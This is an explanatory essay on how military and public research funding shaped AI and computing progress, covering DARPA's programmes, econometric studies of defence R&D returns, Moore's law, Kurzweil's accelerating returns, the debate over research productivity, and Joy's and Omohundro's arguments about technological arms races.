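| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252 | 116 |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257 | 92 |
| 1988 | 86 | 188 | 274 | 115 |

The total rose by 49% in 1985 and 60% in 1986, but by only 2% and 7% in the next two years, so spending surged briefly rather than growing exponentially. The Defense Department supplied about 84% of the money in both 1984 and 1988.

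Private investors followed, and companies sold expert systems, which were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. They also sold special computers to run them, called Lisp machines after a programming language popular in AI. These machines were very expensive, and cheaper workstations from Sun Microsystems and others soon destroyed the market for them. DARPA had helped Sun too, by funding the Stanford research behind its first computer, and universities spending DARPA money accounted for 80% of Sun's sales in its first year. Customers also began to doubt expert systems, which could fail after a small change in the facts or in working practice.

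Contractors struggled to meet the milestones for the three military projects. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it promised, although parts of it were technically successful. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, Gwern suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. If so, more money would not have helped much.

DARPA ended Strategic Computing without mass closures. It kept the parts that had worked, especially the research on computers with many processors, and continued them as high-performance computing, whose aims included better weather forecasts. AI became less prominent, though the agency still spent about $60 million on intelligent systems and software in 1995. Its budget for basic research in information science, which included AI, fell from $35 million a year in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. The military got some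 use out of the earlier research. A planning program, DART, helped move troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and a former director of the agency claimed that DART had justified everything DARPA had ever spent on AI.

### Benchmarks and contests

Because of the argument over Harpy, DARPA agreed on evaluation methods with the researchers in advance when it returned to speech recognition in 1984. It then held annual evaluations with the government's standards bureau, in which every group worked on the same tasks and materials. Companies and universities without DARPA contracts also took part, including some from Britain and France. Everyone could see which method had done best, and most groups quickly adopted it. Critics thought this discouraged unusual approaches, because a group with a promising but immature idea would come last.

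With the Grand Challenges, DARPA went further and paid only for success. Congress had decided in 2000 that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles should be able to operate without a crew by 2015. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over a desert course of about 140 miles, but none got further than about seven miles. In October 2005 it repeated the race over 132 miles and doubled the prize. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford's won. In the Urban Challenge of November 2007, vehicles had to obey traffic rules and avoid each other in mock city streets. Six completed the course, and Carnegie Mellon's team won the $2 million first prize.

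Prizes are cheap for the sponsor because the losers pay for their own work. In the desert races, teams raised money from car makers, technology companies and other backers, and much of it might never have gone to driverless vehicles otherwise. The prizes don't explain all of the progress between 2004 and 2005, because Carnegie Mellon had been building driverless vehicles since the 1980s, partly with money from Strategic Computing. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the driverless-car project it started in 2009.

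### Whether the money drove the research

Funding and research activity mostly rose and fell together in these decades, but this does not show that funding drove the research. If machine translation was failing for technical reasons, that failure would explain why it lost both its funding and researchers' interest. The same problem affects the Lighthill report, the end of DARPA's first speech programme and the end of Strategic Computing, because in each case the sponsors were disappointed before they cut the money.

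Funding changes that had little to do with research results are better evidence. The Air Force saved Whirlwind because of the threat from Soviet bombers, and the project went on to produce a new kind of memory. DARPA began its grants to AI laboratories soon after the leading computer company decided against broad support for the field. It is hard to see who else would have paid for laboratories of that size in the 1960s, so this is probably the strongest evidence that military money caused research to grow. The Mansfield Amendment also came from outside the field, but it is a weak test of what happens when money disappears, because the main AI laboratories kept most of theirs. Its clearest effect was to change the kind of work they did.

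The AI researcher David Waltz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that systems for detecting credit card fraud and understanding speech would not exist without three decades of federal support. Speech recognition is a doubtful example. DARPA paid for important work at Carnegie, but the statistical method that eventually succeeded came largely from mathematicians and engineers outside AI, and IBM kept working on the problem after DARPA had stopped. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI. But the web ran on the internet, which had grown out of earlier DARPA research.

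Output can also grow while the research budget shrinks. The number of AI-related patents granted each year in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, about 22% a year, even though DARPA's basic research budget fell in the second half of that period. Private firms held the vast majority of the patents. The National Research Council attributes part of the increase to new rules on patenting algorithms and part to the growing commercial value of AI. Some of the patents may also have drawn on research DARPA had funded ten or twenty years earlier, so comparing funding and output year by year could miss the connection.

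Counts of scientific papers show little about how AI research grew in this period. Bornmann and colleagues found that the physical and technical sciences grew steadily after 1943, with no break during the cuts of the 1970s or the boom of the 1980s. But AI was such a small part of those sciences that the number of AI papers could have halved without noticeably changing the total.

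## 1948 to 2021: whether defence research money added to research as a whole

Promising research attracts money, which can make funding look more effective than it is. Funding can also appear to reduce research when a government rescues a struggling industry, because companies there were already cutting back. Several groups of economists have therefore looked for changes in funding that had little to do with the state of the research. Defence budgets are useful for this because they rise and fall with wars, elections and treaties.

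### How companies respond to swings in defence budgets

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) found in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* that when government-funded research in an industry rises by 10%, companies there increase the research they pay for themselves by 5% to 6%, an effect called crowding in. The more detailed figures given here come from the August 2020 revision of the working paper, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), which covers 26 industries in 26 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009.

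Their method uses an instrument, meaning something that changes the suspected cause but has no other connection with the result. For each industry, country and year, they calculated how much defence money the industry could expect:

predicted defence R&D = industry's expected share × country's total defence R&D

Aerospace companies depend heavily on defence money and textile companies hardly at all, so when a country's defence research budget rises, the prediction for aerospace rises by far more dollars than the one for textiles. Most countries publish no breakdown by industry, so Moretti and colleagues used the previous year's shares in the United States and France. For each country, they gave more weight to whichever of the two had more similar patents. A government that favoured a promising industry therefore could not affect the shares, except in the United States and France.

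They then estimated how government-funded research in an industry changes with the prediction, and found that it is about 1% higher when the prediction is 10% higher. Next, they took only the part of the change in public money that the prediction explains and compared it with private research a year later. They allowed for lasting differences between industries in each country, worldwide booms in particular industries and each country's long-term trend.

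National spending on defence R&D changed for reasons that are hard to connect with the progress of research. American defence R&D was above 0.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the late 1980s, fell to 0.45% by 2001 with the end of the Cold War, and rose again after the 11 September attacks. Germany kept shrinking its armed forces after 2001. Japan, whose constitution commits it to pacifism, started a surveillance satellite programme in response to North Korean missile tests.

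In the preferred estimate, 10% more public money brings 5.2% more private research. Without the instrument, the relationship is only about a third as strong, possibly because governments tend to support industries that are falling behind. Errors in the data could also explain the difference.

One objection is that after an event like the September attacks, manufacturers might do more research simply because they expect new aircraft orders. Moretti and colleagues checked whether military pay and equipment purchases, which bring demand but no research money, also predicted private research, and found that they did not. Leaving out the United States or France hardly changed the result.

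A more serious weakness is that the instrument varies mostly between countries and years, not between industries. When Moretti and colleagues tried to allow for everything that changed in a country in a given year, the instrument became too weak to use. Some other national policy that changed along with the defence budget could therefore explain part of the effect. They checked research tax credits, business taxes and the government's political leaning, and none made much difference.

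They also studied about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015, comparing each firm with itself in other years. A 10% increase in public money brought only 1.2% more private research, and the margin of error is just wide enough to include no effect. The estimate for whole French industries was higher, at 3.5%, possibly because a firm's rivals also respond.

Percentages can mislead here, because governments pay for only a small part of company research in most industries. At average spending levels, the OECD estimate means $1 of public money brings in $6 of private money, while the estimate for French firms means €1 brings in €0.85. In American aerospace, where the government pays for a much larger share of the research, Moretti and colleagues calculated that about $3.0 billion of defence R&D in 2002 brought in $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents per dollar. The $6 figure is probably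 too high for industries that rely on military contracts.

Public money could increase private research spending in several ways. A company may use a laboratory built for a military contract in civilian projects that would not have justified the cost of building it. The contract may also help a company that cannot borrow enough for risky work, or produce knowledge that its rivals can build on. But if there were no spare scientists to hire, the extra spending would only raise salaries. In the OECD data, increases in public money go with much larger increases in the number of research staff than in their pay, but this is a simple correlation. The estimates that used the instrument were too imprecise to be useful.

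### Effects abroad and on productivity

Government-funded research in one country also seems to increase private research in the same industry elsewhere. Moretti and colleagues averaged government-funded research across other countries, giving more weight to those that were similar or nearby. A 10% rise in this average was associated with 1.5% more private research in the home country when they measured similarity by income per person, and 9.1% more when they measured it by the kinds of technology each country patents. They found no clear effect when they measured it by education. They used the instrument only for domestic government funding, so the evidence on foreign funding is weaker.

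Private research abroad had no such benefit, and in some estimates companies did less research when their foreign competitors did more. Moretti and colleagues suggest that governments may require publication of the results or pay for more basic work.

Defence R&D has a small effect on total factor productivity (TFP). If predicted defence R&D rose permanently by one percentage point of an industry's output, annual TFP growth would rise from 0.98% to 1.06%. That would be a huge increase, since the American total was only about 0.5% of output. After September 2001, American defence R&D rose from 0.45% to 0.60% of GDP in three years. Moretti and colleagues estimate that this increased TFP growth by 0.005 percentage points a year, at a time when TFP was growing by about 0.4%. The French data could not confirm any effect on productivity because the instrument was far too weak.

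### Seventy years of decisions by Congress

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the whole American economy instead of separate industries. The December 2025 version covers research appropriations from 1947 to 2019 for five agencies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. These agencies account for about 90% of federal research money.

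They picked out every year in which an agency's research money rose by at least 5% or fell by at least 2.5% after inflation. This gave 257 changes. For each, they read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find out why Congress had acted. They judged 46 of the changes to be responses to the state of the economy, such as the extra health research in the 2009 stimulus package, and set them aside. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as building missile submarines, landing on the Moon or curing cancer.

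Economists call an unexpected change of this kind a shock. To trace its effects, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated a separate equation for each quarter up to 15 years ahead. In simplified form:

y(t + h) = c(h) + γ(h) × z(t) + controls + error

Here z(t) is the change in appropriations in quarter t, divided by the government's existing research capital, which is the accumulated value of past research spending after depreciation. The outcome h quarters later, such as TFP, is y(t + h), c(h) is a constant, and γ(h) measures the effect of z(t) on that outcome. They dated each shock to the appropriation rather than the spending, because contractors know about the money long before it arrives. Research capital peaks eight to ten years after Congress appropriates the money.

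Congress may also respond to promising new technologies. Fieldhouse and Mertens could not rule this out by reading its documents, so they controlled for past productivity and for the share prices of high-tech, manufacturing and health companies, which should rise when investors hear of valuable new ideas.

They estimated defence and nondefence shocks separately and found very different effects. The first five rows of the table show the effect of a shock that raises government research capital by 1% at its peak. The last row shows the effect per dollar added to the defence or nondefence part of that capital.

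| Outcome | After a nondefence shock | After a defence shock |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | About 0.2% higher after 15 years | Higher from the second to the eighth year, then no clear effect |
| Index of valuable patents | Up to 2% higher | Temporary fall |
| New doctorates in science and engineering | Over 1% higher after about ten years | Temporary fall |
| Number of researchers | Up to 0.5% higher after three to eight years, later lower | Higher at first, later lower |
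| New books on technology | Higher after three to eight years | Little change |
| Private research capital | Up to 20 cents higher | Up to 85 cents higher after about five years, later up to 88 cents lower |

Civilian research money increased the number of researchers and several measures of their output. Defence money gave private research a larger but temporary boost, and companies ended up with less research capital than they would otherwise have had.

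Fieldhouse and Mertens calculated the return on nondefence research after removing the effect of the roads, schools and other infrastructure that state and local governments built after the same shocks. They found that each 1% increase in government research capital raised TFP by about 0.11%. This capital is worth about 6% of GDP, so an extra dollar of it adds roughly 0.11 / 0.06, or $1.80, to output every year. Across their more reliable estimates, the return is 140% to 210% a year, before subtracting about 16% for depreciation. For comparison, they cite estimated returns of 12.4% on public infrastructure and 55% on private research.

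The evidence for these returns depends heavily on the space race. NASA received the largest share of the extra money, and without its appropriations the estimates stay about the same size but become much less certain. Leaving out the late 1950s and early 1960s makes the result only marginally significant. For defence research, the corresponding estimates run from −0.13% to 0.20%, with margins of error so wide that Fieldhouse and Mertens could not tell whether the effect is positive or negative.

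### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies agree on private spending for the first few years. Moretti and colleagues measured it one year after the public money arrived, and Fieldhouse and Mertens found that it peaked after about five years. Their estimates are also fairly close, at 64 cents per public dollar in American aerospace and up to 85 cents in the American economy. But Moretti and colleagues measured too early to see the later fall.

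Fieldhouse and Mertens do not explain why private research fell. Spending on defence research drops back about a decade after the shock, and companies that had expanded to win military contracts may then have cut their own programmes. Defence money is unlikely to explain the long-term growth of company research. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that business research capital grew from about 1% of GDP just after the Second World War to almost 15% in recent years, even though federal research funding has shrunk relative to the economy since the late 1960s.

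Results for industries also may not add up to a national total. If an aerospace company hires engineers away from a car maker, comparing the two industries exaggerates the gain in aerospace because the car maker has lost staff, while national data include both the gain and the loss. But the industry estimates also leave out benefits to other industries, such as car makers using a material developed for aircraft, so the true total could be larger or smaller than they suggest.

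The two studies' findings on productivity differ less than they seem to. If the gain that Moretti and colleagues estimated for the years after 2001 had lasted for 15 years, TFP would have ended up about 0.075% higher. Defence makes up about two-fifths of government research capital on average, so raising defence research by a third for 15 years would increase that capital by roughly 13%. TFP would therefore rise by less than 0.01% for each 1% increase in government research capital, compared with about 0.2% after a nondefence shock. An effect that small is well within Fieldhouse and Mertens's margin of error, so they could not have detected it.

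Moretti and colleagues expected the gains from public research to grow over several decades, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the gain from defence research had disappeared by the end of the 15 years they tracked. Fifteen years may be too short to judge military research, which took much longer than that to produce commercial speech recognition.

Some evidence supports a longer delay. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite Gross and Sampat (2023), who found that American research programmes in the Second World War helped centres of technology grow after the war and increased long-term innovation. Fieldhouse and Mertens lacked detailed enough figures to include the war in their own study, but they think wartime research may partly explain the fast productivity growth of the 1950s. They also cite Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), who found that increases in military spending raise productivity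 in the long run because more of the government's budget goes to research. But the Second World War was an unusual case, and some of the centres' growth may have come at the expense of other places.

The kind of research may matter more than the delay. After a nondefence shock, up to 32 cents of each extra dollar went to basic research, and funding for basic research stayed high even after total funding had fallen back. After a defence shock, up to 66 cents went to development, such as turning a design into a working weapon. Other companies can usually learn less from development work than from a new scientific result.

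Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest secrecy as another reason, since civilian companies cannot use results they never see. The evidence for this is mixed. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) analysed patents filed by organisations that work for the military and, after allowing for other influences, found no significant difference in how fast military and civilian technologies spread. But the most secret inventions are the least likely to appear in ordinary patent records, so the comparison probably misses the cases where secrecy matters most.

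### What changes when companies choose the project

How the military commissions research also affects what it gets. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) studied a US Air Force programme that gives research awards to small businesses. None of its projects are secret, which the researchers say is also true of the vast majority of defence R&D. In the conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for something very specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

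Three evaluators scored each proposal independently. The Air Force ranked the proposals by score and funded those above a cutoff. Companies just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to the award. Howell and colleagues used this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, to study 2,283 companies that entered between 2017 and 2019 and had not won such an award before. They followed the companies until early 2023.

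Winning an open award made a company 11.4 percentage points more likely to get a military contract outside the programme, a large effect given that only about 17% of the companies in the sample got one. It raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points, compared with an average of about 7%, and the chance of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points, compared with about 11%. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes and only made the company more likely to win further awards from the same programme. Conventional awards had no such benefits before 2018 either, so the open competitions do not explain the lack of benefit.

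Open competitions attracted younger companies, many in places like Silicon Valley, and these companies might have made better use of any award. Howell and colleagues therefore looked at companies that had previously entered conventional competitions, and found that open awards helped them too. Conventional awards also led to more patenting when the Air Force was less specific about what it wanted. The benefit of open awards therefore seems to come at least partly from the freedom to choose a project.

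This is the clearest evidence in these studies that defence money can increase civilian research, but it comes from a small part of the defence budget. The Pentagon spent $1.32 billion on its small business research programme in 2018, and $78.1 billion on all defence R&D in 2016. The results also cover only a few years, and the winners may have attracted venture capital that would otherwise have gone to other companies.

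### Artificial intelligence

None of these studies measured AI research separately. Moretti and colleagues used data on industries as broad as chemicals or computing machinery, and their international data end in 2009. Their French survey includes about 7,500 software and data firms, but only 115 of them received defence research money in 36 years. Fieldhouse and Mertens combined all defence research. AI received well under 1% of American defence R&D even in 1988, at the height of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which was far too little for any benefit to show up in national productivity.

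The main results from the Air Force competitions also combine all kinds of technology. One winner, Anduril, was founded in 2017 and makes military software and hardware. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. But it already had venture capital, and one company's record is not enough to tell what would have happened without the award.

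The older estimates don't carry over directly to AI today. Private funding for American AI research is at least a hundred times federal funding, according to Stanford University's review. If 10% more public money still brought 5.2% more private money, each extra federal dollar would bring in at least $52 from companies, which is hard to believe.

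## 1965 to 2025: why growth continued, and what it took to sustain it

Computer chips improved at the same percentage rate for half a century. Studies of research budgets cover the ten or fifteen years after governments spent more or less, and don't explain why improvement lasted that long. Ray Kurzweil argued that each advance supplies better tools for making the next. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that chip companies kept up the pace only by putting far more research effort into it. Bill Joy and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed to rivalry, because no company or army wants to fall behind.

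All of these explanations could be right, but they imply different outcomes if research budgets stopped growing. Progress would continue at the same pace if it feeds itself, but would slow down if it depends on rising effort.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran the research laboratories of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, predicted that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. He based this on the cost per component. A simple chip and its package cost about the same however many components they held, so adding components made each one cheaper. Beyond a certain number, too many chips came out faulty and the cost per component rose again. The number that made each component cheapest was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component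 would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965.

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964. That is a weak basis for a ten-year forecast, but the forecast came true. In 1975 he, by then at Intel, lowered the expected pace to one doubling every two years, which is how people usually state Moore's law today. This cut expected growth from 100% a year to about 41%.

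Most of the first chips went into missiles and spacecraft. But Moore wrote that by 1965, most makers of commercial computers were designing or building machines that used chips. His forecast depended on falling costs, not on further military orders.

The museum calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the industry adopted it as a target and expected its engineers to keep up. If each improvement is harder than the last, companies must spend more on research to stay on schedule, even though the line on the chart stays straight. Nobody can therefore tell from the chart alone whether chips kept improving because earlier advances made later ones possible or because companies spent more on research.

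### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated Moore's law as one example of a much older pattern. He regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution and thought two kinds of feedback speed up both. First, people use the methods developed at one stage to create the next, so progress is exponential. Second, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources, so the growth rate itself rises.

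Kurzweil accepted that any single method of computing eventually stops improving. He expected engineers to stop shrinking transistors by 2019 at the latest, when the parts would be only a few atoms wide, but he thought another method would take over. By his count, this had already happened four times, as computing moved from mechanical calculators to relays, then to vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

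His main evidence was the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 famous calculators and computers. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. Speed and price are at least measurable, but choosing machines for their fame may exaggerate the growth. An early computer could become famous for being the first of its kind even if it was expensive, while a later one might be famous for being cheap. This could explain a few of the doublings, but not most.

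The acceleration is less certain than the growth. If Kurzweil's pattern had continued after 2001, computing power per dollar would now be doubling in well under a year. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) puts the long-run doubling time at roughly two years. It cites several researchers who think Moore's law has slowed, though others disagree.

Kurzweil judged the pace of technology as a whole by the time between milestones. By his account, the first steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, and the major changes of the Cambrian period took tens of millions. Stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and recent changes such as the World Wide Web took only a few. He concluded that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at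 the 2001 rate. He seems to have applied the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, doubling every decade gives about 14,800 years.

Kurzweil chose the milestones himself, however, and people know recent history in much more detail than ancient history. Suppose someone lists one important event from each of four dates: 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so change appears to speed up tenfold at each step. Someone who chose events the same way in 1900 or 1500 would have found the same acceleration leading up to their own time. There is also no unit of progress by which the wheel and the web each count as one step.

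### How much feedback exponential growth needs

Progress can feed on itself without being exponential, because the feedback may be too weak. Economists who study growth use an equation that includes both feedback and effort:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures the feedback from past progress. If φ is above zero, the same research team adds more to an advanced technology than to a primitive one.

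Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g_A = δ R^λ A^(φ − 1)

Growth is steady only if the right-hand side stays constant. When R grows at the rate g_R and A at the rate g_A, the right-hand side grows at λ g_R + (φ − 1) g_A. Setting that to zero gives the condition for steady growth:

λ g_R = (1 − φ) g_A

If φ is 1, the right-hand side is zero and a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. If φ is above 1, constant effort produces hyperbolic growth. If φ is below 1, effort must keep rising or growth will slow. Better tools therefore sustain exponential growth without extra effort only if φ is at least 1. Kurzweil did not estimate how strong this feedback was.

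### What it took to keep chips improving

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how much research effort Moore's law had required. They divided companies' research spending by the pay of scientists, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains that the spending figures came from dozens of semiconductor firms. Between 1971 and 2014 this measure of effort rose 18-fold, while chip density kept growing by about 35% a year. (The 35% is a continuous rate. It equals about 42% from one year to the next, or one doubling every two years.)

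An 18-fold rise over 43 years is about 6.7% a year. If λ is 1, the condition for steady growth then gives a φ of about 0.8. The feedback that Kurzweil described is therefore real and strong in chips, but it is too weak to sustain exponential growth on its own, and rising effort made up the difference.

With λ = 1 and φ = 0.8, effort must grow by 0.2 × 35%, or 7% a year, so companies have to double their research every ten years to double chip density every two. If they freeze their effort instead, the growth rate falls as density rises:

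dg/dt = −(1 − φ) g² = −0.2 g²

If growth starts at 35% a year, the growth rate after t years of the freeze is g = 0.35 / (1 + 0.07 t). The rate halves when 0.07 t reaches 1, after about 14 years.

| Years since the freeze | Growth rate with frozen effort | Density with frozen effort | Density if effort grows by 7% a year | Effort if it grows by 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
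| 10 | 21% | 14 | 33 | 2 |
| 20 | 15% | 80 | 1,100 | 4 |
| 40 | 9% | 790 | 1.2 million | 16 |

If research effort had stayed constant, chips would still have improved enormously, but not exponentially. How quickly growth would have slowed depends on λ, which can't be estimated from the chip figures. If λ is 0.5, the same history implies a φ of about 0.9, and the growth rate would have taken about 29 years to halve.

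The equation also suggests that a sudden increase in funding would speed up progress only temporarily. If companies doubled their chip research overnight and then kept raising it by 7% a year, density would at first grow by 70% a year, but the rate would gradually fall back to 35%. Chips would end up 32 times as dense as they would otherwise have been, or about ten years ahead of schedule. If companies later cut their research back to its old path, most of that lead would eventually disappear. For density to grow permanently faster, research would have to keep growing by more than 7% a year.

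No industry can raise its research by 7% a year forever in an economy that grows by 3%, because research would eventually absorb all of its income. Price used the same kind of reasoning to argue that science would run out of scientists. If research effort could grow only as fast as the economy, density would still grow. With φ at 0.8, its growth would settle at 0.03 / 0.2, or 15% a year, and the doubling time would be 4.6 years instead of two.

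Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in other fields too. According to Asterisk, yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort to improve them rose 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

### Disputes over what counts as an idea

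The best-known criticism is that the result depends on how one measures an idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues reworked the chip example in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Bloom and colleagues assumed that an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, so if it takes 18 times as many researchers to produce the same percentage growth, each is one-eighteenth as productive. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,197-fold, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971.

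Guzey and colleagues also found that Bloom and colleagues measured research output differently in different fields. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved rather than percentage growth in life expectancy, because life expectancy had risen in a roughly straight line. Crop yields had also risen in straight lines, but for those they used percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues object that if economists choose the unit to fit past progress, the output of ideas will always look constant, and any rise in the number of researchers will look like a fall in productivity. With another plausible unit, the productivity of medical research rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

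This is a fair objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It weakens the finding about exponential growth much less, because exponential growth is defined in percentages. Bloom and colleagues conceded that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Both calculations for chips also fit the equation when φ is near 0.8. A researcher in 2014 added tens of thousands of times as many transistors as one in 1971, but the total had grown by an even larger factor, so each researcher's percentage contribution was smaller.

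Clancy's OECD review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, illustrates the disagreement with American maize. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose from about 100 to about 150 bushels per acre, by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels a year. As yields rose, that gain became a smaller share of the total, so annual growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would call this a fall in research productivity, but their critics would not. The definition of research effort also matters. Clancy describes effort as constant during most of the period in which Bloom and colleagues found it rising many times over, presumably because their measure counted only research aimed at particular crops.

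Timing is another problem. Alston and Pardey, in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues compared productivity growth with the number of researchers in the same year. Research builds up a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and gradually loses its value. This matters most where the trend in research budgets has changed, because this year's growth may reflect budgets from decades ago. It matters less for chips. When research effort grows at a steady rate, the stock of knowledge and effort measured ten years earlier both grow at that same rate. Allowing for the delay would therefore still leave a large fall in research productivity.

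Some critics think that studying a single technology is misleading, because inventors replace old technologies with new ones. Breeding faster horses may have become very hard, but engineers built cars instead. Kurzweil's sequence of computing methods relies on the same idea. Bloom and colleagues tried to account for this by using broader measures, including company sales and TFP, and also found declines. Clancy points out weaknesses in these measures too. A company's profits can rise because it enters a larger market, and American TFP growth has slowed since 2000 partly because consumers spend more on services and workers relocate less often.

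Two groups of economists have reached more optimistic conclusions using data on individual American companies. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D had increased. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of the paper put the rise at 50% since 1977, but the ratio varied so much between firms that the researchers could not be sure it had risen at all. Breakthrough patents, which are worded differently from earlier patents but similarly to later ones, tripled per dollar of R&D.

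Fort and colleagues also found that companies with more patents still grow faster, but that companies now grow less for other reasons. An article in Asterisk suggests that better firms have become worse at taking customers from weaker ones, which would explain why productivity growth slowed even though companies kept inventing. But patent counts also rise when the law makes patents easier to get or more useful in court. Counts of breakthrough patents are less affected by such changes, although they still depend on how lawyers word the documents. Neither count can establish how much chips improved, but engineers can measure that directly.

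In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate that the return on an extra dollar of R&D had doubled since the 1970s. They argue that if research had become as unproductive as Bloom and colleagues claim, managers would have noticed and cut R&D spending, but spending has grown strongly. They think that research has become better at producing useful ideas, but that rivals' inventions make those ideas obsolete sooner. The spreadsheet program VisiCalc, for example, came out in 1979, soon faced more than 18 competitors and lost its lead after Lotus released a better product in 1983.

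A company can earn a high return on research without society as a whole doing so. Lotus's research paid well, but part of the profit came from customers it took from VisiCalc. Companies may also have good reason to spend more as research becomes less productive. A 35% improvement in chips is worth far more to a company that sells a billion of them than to one that sells a million, so a larger market can justify a more expensive improvement.

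Despite the arguments, Clancy finds considerable agreement about the data. With few exceptions, improving a technology at a constant percentage rate has required more and more research effort, as it has in drug discovery. Measures of science are harder to interpret, but several also suggest a slowdown. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine went to discoveries published in the previous twenty years, compared with about half today. Each further percentage gain may be inherently harder to find. Institutions may also be a cause, for instance because companies have withdrawn from basic science or scientists chase citations. If so, better institutions could restore some of the lost productivity without more money.

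### Rivalry as a source of money

Joy thought companies would keep paying for research in robotics and genetic engineering because they were competing for large profits. If commercial competition drives the research, a government could not stop it just by cancelling a weapons programme. Joy's essay was a warning, and The Register (2000) reported that his main concern was destructive self-replication, meaning robots or engineered organisms that copy themselves out of control. Kurzweil rejected Joy's proposal that people should give up the most dangerous research, but usually defended him against critics who thought the technologies were a century away.

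Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems are imminent*, added military competition. He argued that because people are slow, machines that act without waiting for a human decision give their users an advantage wherever speed matters. Traders in financial markets compete over milliseconds, and a missile defence system such as Israel's Iron Dome has very little time to react. Omohundro thought the pressure to use such machines was strongest in war. He cited a 2010 Air Force report, which predicted that humans would be the weakest link in many systems by 2030, and a 2011 Defense Department report, which named full autonomy as the ultimate goal for ground-based weapons.

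Omohundro also saw a commercial reason unrelated to speed. A company can copy a program that runs a business by itself very cheaply, while a business that needs staff is expensive to duplicate. He expected arms races in business as well as in war, and very powerful autonomous systems within about a decade. His journal article *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* includes a version of the argument and concentrates on how such systems might cause harm.

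Joy and Omohundro both assume that falling behind is worse than staying in the race and that rivals cannot agree to stop. Omohundro mentioned a newspaper's view that a robotic arms race was inevitable unless nations decided together to avoid one, so he knew an agreement was at least possible. The military reports he cited show that planners wanted autonomous weapons, but not how much governments would spend on them or whether the research would succeed.

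Even a permanent race need not produce exponential growth. If two armies matched each other's research budgets but held them constant, then in the chip example their progress would slow by half in 14 years. To sustain exponential growth, rivalry would have to make them raise their budgets by a similar percentage every year. Omohundro did not need to explain such a rise, because he assumed that the power of computer hardware would keep growing exponentially and that the arms races would "ride on" it. He acknowledged that physical exponentials eventually turn into S-curves, but noted that many people had wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law.

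Military rivalry has raised spending in bursts, as it did for SAGE and Strategic Computing. Such spending can start or rescue a field, but it tends to level off or shrink when the threat changes.

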